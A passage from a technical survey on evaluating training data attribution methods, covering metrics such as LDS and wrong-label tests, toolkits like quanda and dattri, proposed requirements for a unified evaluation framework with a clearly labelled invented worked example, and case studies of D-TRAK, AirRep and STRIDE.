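None of the three does. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* still says that the question of how to evaluate attribution "remains open". The quanda documentation gives each metric's range, which for most is 0 to 1, and says whether higher or lower is better, but the same score can mean very different things on different metrics. A random ranking scores 0.5 on the wrong-label test but about 0.001 on the Tiny ImageNet shortcut test, so 0.5 would be a strong result on the shortcut test.

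For one pair of metrics, an exact conversion exists. quanda and *dattri* both test for wrong labels, but quanda plots the labels found against the share of data inspected, and *dattri* plots them against the false positive rate. If p is the share of wrong labels and A is the area under *dattri*'s curve, the area under quanda's curve is

p/2 + (1 − p)A

When 30% of the labels are wrong, a method that scores 0.90 on dattri's measure scores 0.78 on quanda's. A formula can convert one score to the other because both summarise the same ranking of the same examples. No such formula links LDS and the wrong-label test, because LDS uses the scores between training examples and queries, while the wrong-label test uses only self-influence.

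Researchers can still study how two metrics relate by running both on the same model. *quanda* makes this easier because benchmarks that share a model and data, such as those for class detection and LDS, can reuse one set of attribution scores. The tests with wrong labels or planted shortcuts need a model trained on altered data, so if their results differ from those of an LDS benchmark on unaltered data, the difference could come from the metric or the model. In *dattri*, only the two MNIST settings have more than one metric.

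For language models, the most useful comparison would be between LDS and tests that are feasible on large models, such as fact retrieval and the tail-patch score. quanda's GPT-2 benchmarks include those tests but not LDS, and *dattri*'s GPT-2 setting includes only LDS. Bergson can run both LDS and a retrieval test, but the *Bergson* paper reports no retrieval scores for the methods in its LDS table.

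## What would a unified evaluation framework need?

The toolkits provide shared code, and the ready-made benchmarks in quanda and *dattri* also fix the models and data. A unified framework would also need rules for what researchers declare before a comparison, hold equal during it and report afterwards.

### Seven requirements

Researchers should declare the target before they compute any scores, because a test for one target can mark correct answers to another as errors. Influence functions, for example, can be exact about a tiny change in an example's weight and still misjudge the effect of deleting it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* distinguishes three questions of this kind:

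- What happens if we remove example z? The effect is f(θ₋z) − f(θ).
- What happens if we give z slightly more weight, 1 + ε instead of 1? The effect is ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0.
- What happens if we replace the data mixture w with w′? The effect is f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

The declaration must also state what stays fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* deals with learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive next, so removing one record changes the later records too. Two evaluators will find different "true" effects if one replays the old data and the other lets the learner collect new data.

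Two papers with the same target can still disagree if they train different models. Fixed models, data and output measures would prevent discrepancies like the one between EK-FAC's two published LDS scores on GPT2-small. Some researchers already copy each other's set-ups for this reason. *FrED* (2026), which estimates influence using a knowledge graph, repeats the training and image-generation steps that *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used for ArtBench, a collection of paintings. But each new set of training runs adds its own noise, even with the same set-up. Sharing the retrained models' outputs, as Vary and colleagues do, avoids this noise and saves others from retraining the models.

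Scores also need an uncertainty interval and a correction for training noise. Without the correction, a method tested with five seeds can appear better than a more accurate one tested with a single seed. Two seeds per subset are often enough, but not always. To keep their estimates stable, Vary and colleagues never let the correction reduce the variance of the outputs to less than a quarter of its observed value, so it can at most double a score. With two seeds, this limit leaves the corrected score too low when the noise-to-signal ratio λ exceeds 6. On CIFAR-10, λ is below 6, so two seeds are enough, but they would not be enough when removing single examples.

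Every method should get the same tuning budget, since Wang and colleagues tripled one method's LDS by changing only its damping constant. Deng and colleagues note that this constant is hard to choose without a ground truth, so fair tuning needs separate retrained models, on subsets and queries that do not count towards the final score. Every method should also get the same compute budget, covering everything it needs, including training the ensemble and anything it learns in advance.

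A unified framework would need simple baselines, because comparing attribution methods only with one another can hide that none of them is worth using. Jiao and colleagues found that such baselines sometimes match or beat attribution, and they ask where attribution is necessary. BM25 and a classifier built for the task are obvious choices. For LDS, an untrained network would be another useful baseline. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that TRAK's scores from random weights improve with ensemble size, as they do with trained models. The gap between the trained and untrained scores would show how much of an LDS depends on what the model has learned.

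When benchmarks differ in several ways at once, we cannot tell why BM25 wins on one and loses on another. A unified framework would need to vary one source of difficulty at a time, as CATT does. Yu and colleagues changed the number of documents per fact and the number of facts separately, and found that the number of facts mattered less. The drawbacks are that their main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours and that every answer in CATT is a single token, which is simpler than the text people usually want to trace.

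The last requirement is to check tests that need little compute against retraining, using models small enough to retrain. This matters because agreement can vary. The tail-patch score agreed well with LDS in one paper by Li and colleagues and poorly in another. The check should include methods of several kinds, report where the two tests disagree, and cover individual findings. For example, two changes raised recall on CATT, so someone using only that test would have recommended both with equal confidence. When Yu and colleagues retrained on FTRACE, only the new loss clearly helped, and token selection sometimes made the result worse.

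### A worked example

The following comparison is invented, including all the numbers. A researcher wants to know whether method A or method B better predicts the effect of changing the training data. The first part of the reporting card describes the set-up:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target | Average effect of retraining on a random subset of the data |
| Model and data | Language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 documents, 200 of which each contain a different false statement |
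| Output | Loss on 500 held-out passages |
| Subset fraction | 50% |
| Retraining | 100 subsets with two independent seeds each: 200 runs, 50 GPU-hours |
| Noise-to-signal ratio λ | 0.40 |
| Tuning | 12 settings per method, tested on separate queries and 20 separate subsets (40 more runs) |
| Scoring budget | 10 GPU-hours per method, including training the ensemble |

With five seeds per subset, the main test would have taken 500 runs and 125 GPU-hours. The second part gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

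| Result (invented) | Method A | Method B | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the ensemble | 4 | 10 | None |
| LDS before noise correction | 0.42 | 0.365 | 0.11 |
| LDS after noise correction | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.53) | 0.40 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.12 |
| LDS with one model, corrected | 0.30 | 0.33 | – |
| False statements whose source is in the top 10 | 58% | 66% | 80% |

The paired difference in corrected LDS, A minus B, is 0.06, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10.

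The correction multiplies each score by √(1 + 0.40/2), or about 1.095. Dividing the corrected scores by √(1 + 0.40/5) gives 0.44 and 0.38, the scores that five seeds would have produced. The researcher can report these figures alongside older results on the same task.

The intervals for A and B overlap, but the methods can still differ, because both are scored against the same retrained models and an unlucky set of runs tends to lower both scores. To find the interval for the difference, the researcher repeatedly resamples the subsets and queries, keeps the two methods' predictions for each subset together, and recomputes the gap. Treating the scores as independent would have given an interval from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero, so the researcher would have missed the difference.

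The card supports only the conclusion that, for this model and dataset and with 10 GPU-hours each, A predicts the average effect of training on random halves better than B does. B scores higher for someone with only one trained model, so the card does not show that A is the better method in that case. BM25 is best at finding the source of a false statement and needs almost no compute, so the card does not support using A for that task either. It also gives no evidence about larger models, removals of single documents, or why this particular finished model gave a particular answer.

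Even the narrow conclusion depends on the models in the two ensembles. Vary and colleagues point out that adding subsets does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the ensemble members. To make a claim about the methods in general, the researcher would have to repeat the scoring with newly trained ensembles.

### One ranking or several?

The most obvious objection to a unified framework is that no single score can serve different targets. The invented card illustrates this. Suppose someone combines the corrected LDS and the share of sources found into a weighted average, where w is the weight on LDS:

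- If w is below 0.33, BM25 comes first.
- If w is between 0.33 and 0.57, B comes first.
- If w is above 0.57, A comes first.

All three can therefore win, and the data cannot determine the right weight because it depends on what the user wants to do.

Schoenegger and Roth found so little agreement between methods from different families that they think each family captures a different notion of influence, and that a full account may need a combination of them. This is a related reason to keep several measures, but low agreement could also mean that some of the methods are inaccurate. The stronger reason is that the targets differ even when they are computed exactly, as with a document that repeats a fact the model already knows.

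One number can give an incomplete evaluation even for a single target. In the earlier LDS calculation, the four training examples had scores of 3, 1, −1 and 0. Adding 2 to each gives 5, 3, 1 and 2. Every subset contains two examples, so every predicted sum rises by 4, the ranking stays the same and the LDS is still 0.94. But the third example, which had a negative score, now appears to support the behaviour. LDS cannot detect this error when all subsets are the same size. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* recommends reporting signs, sizes and rank order separately, because a rank correlation can hide reversed signs and effects close to zero.

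The objection holds against a single overall ranking but not against shared procedures. A common reporting card would make separate studies easier to compare even if it led to a different ranking for each target. Jiao and colleagues' public leaderboard already lets users sort results by task.

### Does usefulness matter more than counterfactual accuracy?

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM around practical tasks because LDS requires more compute than they consider feasible for larger language models, and because a method can predict the effects of retraining without being much help in a specific application. They describe the two kinds of test as complementary, so they are arguing for adding application tests without dropping retraining.

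Application tests also have weaknesses, some of which the DATE-LM paper acknowledges. Each task needs its own design, and the training runs in the pretraining task are so short that they measure only immediate benefits. A low score could also mean either that the attribution was inaccurate or that the task needed something else.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper from November 2026, goes further and argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. It starts from the difference between the past influence of data and its future value. Text that taught a model arithmetic may be of little use once the model can add, while harder text that had no effect earlier may now help.

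A ranking of documents is also useful mainly for the training run that produced it. If attribution reveals why some documents helped, for instance because of a particular structure, developers can filter new data for that property without further attribution. The paper recommends testing such filters on a new corpus against less compute-intensive ways of selecting data, with equal total compute, including the compute spent on discovering the property.

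The paper sets out what different kinds of evidence can establish:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated target | Whether the same data will help in later training |
| What might explain this? | Reading the documents and comparing explanations | Whether the model really relied on that property |
| Does the pattern predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect |
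| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also checks other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, or the change works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the mechanism | Which data to choose next |

Its main example is work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic text in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general language ability. They then looked at individual tokens and found that shared function words and isolated outliers had distorted the document scores. When they penalised dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

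This example favours attribution more than most of the DATE-LM results do, because the analysis of tokens led to a better intervention than deleting documents. But it doesn't meet the position paper's own standard. The larger models were trained on the same text, so nobody knows whether the property carries over to a new corpus. The researchers also didn't compare the intervention with a low-compute toxicity classifier after counting the compute that EK-FAC used. The position paper points out both gaps. It reports no new experiments, but proposes testing whether a property discovered in 10 billion tokens of text can be used to select from a separate 20 billion. It says its position would fail if the resulting filters did not beat selection by perplexity (how well a model predicts the text) or by classifiers at equal total compute.

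One reply is that many people use attribution for something other than choosing pretraining data. An artist may want credit for a generated image, and an auditor may want to know why a finished model gave a harmful answer. A better filter for the next model's training data would not help either of them. Value for pretraining is a good standard for developers but too narrow for attribution as a whole.

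Counterfactual accuracy is also still needed to understand failures. If a filter does not help, either the idea about the data was wrong or the attribution scores behind it were inaccurate. The position paper itself recommends retraining small models to find out which. Success is ambiguous too, because a filter may work for reasons unrelated to the explanation that suggested it. The reporting card should therefore list usefulness for a task and the counterfactual score as separate results.

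### Do gains in LDS carry over to other tests?

A standard metric gives researchers something to optimise, and methods may then improve on the metric without getting better at attribution. Zheng and colleagues offer an early test of this worry. They studied diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise that has been added to an image. If ε is the real noise and ε_θ the prediction, the training loss is the average of ‖ε_θ − ε‖², and the natural way to apply TRAK is to use this loss for the gradients. The researchers found by accident that other functions gave a higher LDS. One of them, ‖ε_θ‖², ignores the correct answer altogether. The two gradients are

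∇‖ε_θ − ε‖² = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ

∇‖ε_θ‖² = 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the second version keeps more of the information in ∇ε_θ, which describes how the parameters affect the prediction. When the prediction is accurate, ε_θ − ε is small and the first gradient shrinks, which resembles the problem with the factor 1 − p in language models. But they say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation. When they blended the two functions in different proportions, the blend equivalent to TRAK had the lowest LDS.

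The researchers found the new method, D-TRAK, by its LDS on CIFAR-2, so a high score there could partly reflect the search. They therefore tested it on other datasets, and deleted the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model and generated images again from the same random seeds. The table gives D-TRAK's gain in LDS over TRAK for generated images, and the median similarity between the old and new images, measured by CLIP, an image-comparison model. Lower similarity means the deletions had a larger effect.

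| Dataset | Gain in LDS | Similarity after TRAK's deletions | Similarity after D-TRAK's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.098 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.068 | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 (paintings) | 0.065 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

The gains carried over to the new datasets and to the deletion test. This is good evidence that the method wasn't merely optimised for the metric, especially since LDS measured the model's loss while the deletion test measured the images themselves. However, part of D-TRAK's lead may come from the settings. On ArtBench-2, TRAK reached a comparable LDS with its best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels per image, though the researchers consider this too much computation for practical use. Both tests also involve retraining, so they don't show whether an artist would recognise the top-ranked images as sources.

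Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimise for retraining outcomes much more directly in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. To build their method, AirRep, they fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out texts. They then trained GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a given text.

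AirRep was evaluated on data it had not seen in training. Besides LDS, the evaluation measured whether the top-ranked training example had the same label as the query. In FLAN, a collection of language tasks, the label is the type of task, and in SafeRLHF it is whether a response is safe.

| Method | LDS, average of four datasets | LDS, FLAN | Same label, FLAN | LDS, SafeRLHF | Same label, SafeRLHF |
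|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 0.077 | 0.009 | 50.6% | 0.268 | 90.6% |
| LoGra, large version | 0.185 | 0.198 | 85.4% | 0.268 | 83.2% |
| AirRep | 0.262 | 0.211 | 86.4% | 0.461 | 87.2% |

On FLAN, training on retraining outcomes greatly improved both measures over GTE-Small. On SafeRLHF, the LDS rose by 0.19 while the share of matching labels fell by 3.4 percentage points. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep could not learn to distinguish harmful text because its training data contained none. The result shows that a large gain in LDS can come with a loss on another test, although the loss does not prove that AirRep's attributions are worse, because the most influential example need not share the query's label. AirRep's lead in LDS also brought no clear advantage in selecting training data, where it performed about as well as the gradient-based methods.

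Much of that lead also depends on how AirRep scores a subset. It uses an attention mechanism that weights each example according to which others are in the subset, rather than adding up fixed scores. A version trained without this mechanism had an average LDS of 0.198, only slightly above LoGra's 0.185. Sun and colleagues say that the mechanism also improves the embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weighting alone. Predicting a subset's effect directly is a reasonable goal, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary LDS. A framework should list the two separately, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* does.

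AirRep also shows why the compute budget should include any training a method needs in advance. The researchers estimate that AirRep, including its training from scratch, uses as much compute as LoGra (5.6 GPU-hours) when a user has about 475,000 examples to process, and less beyond that. But this estimate uses a version of AirRep trained on less data, and compares it with a smaller version of LoGra whose average LDS is 0.138 instead of 0.185.

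*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) builds part of the LDS metric into its method. STRIDE learns small changes to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets, then computes each example's score from them. One term in its training loss, which the paper calls "LDS Regularization", penalises imitated effects that are not close to a sum of individual contributions. The term uses STRIDE's own imitations, not the retrained models behind the final LDS, so it does not amount to training on the test. But if two documents have a real joint effect, the term pushes STRIDE to ignore it, and an LDS based on summed scores does not reward keeping it. Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods they compared for pretraining data, and they also test it on leave-one-out retraining and data selection.

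None of these cases shows a method that raised its LDS by exploiting a flaw in the metric. The more immediate danger is that anyone can now tune a method on the few hundred subsets in a published retraining bank and then report its score on those same subsets. A framework could prevent this by keeping the outputs for some subsets private and scoring submitted predictions against them, as machine-learning competitions do.
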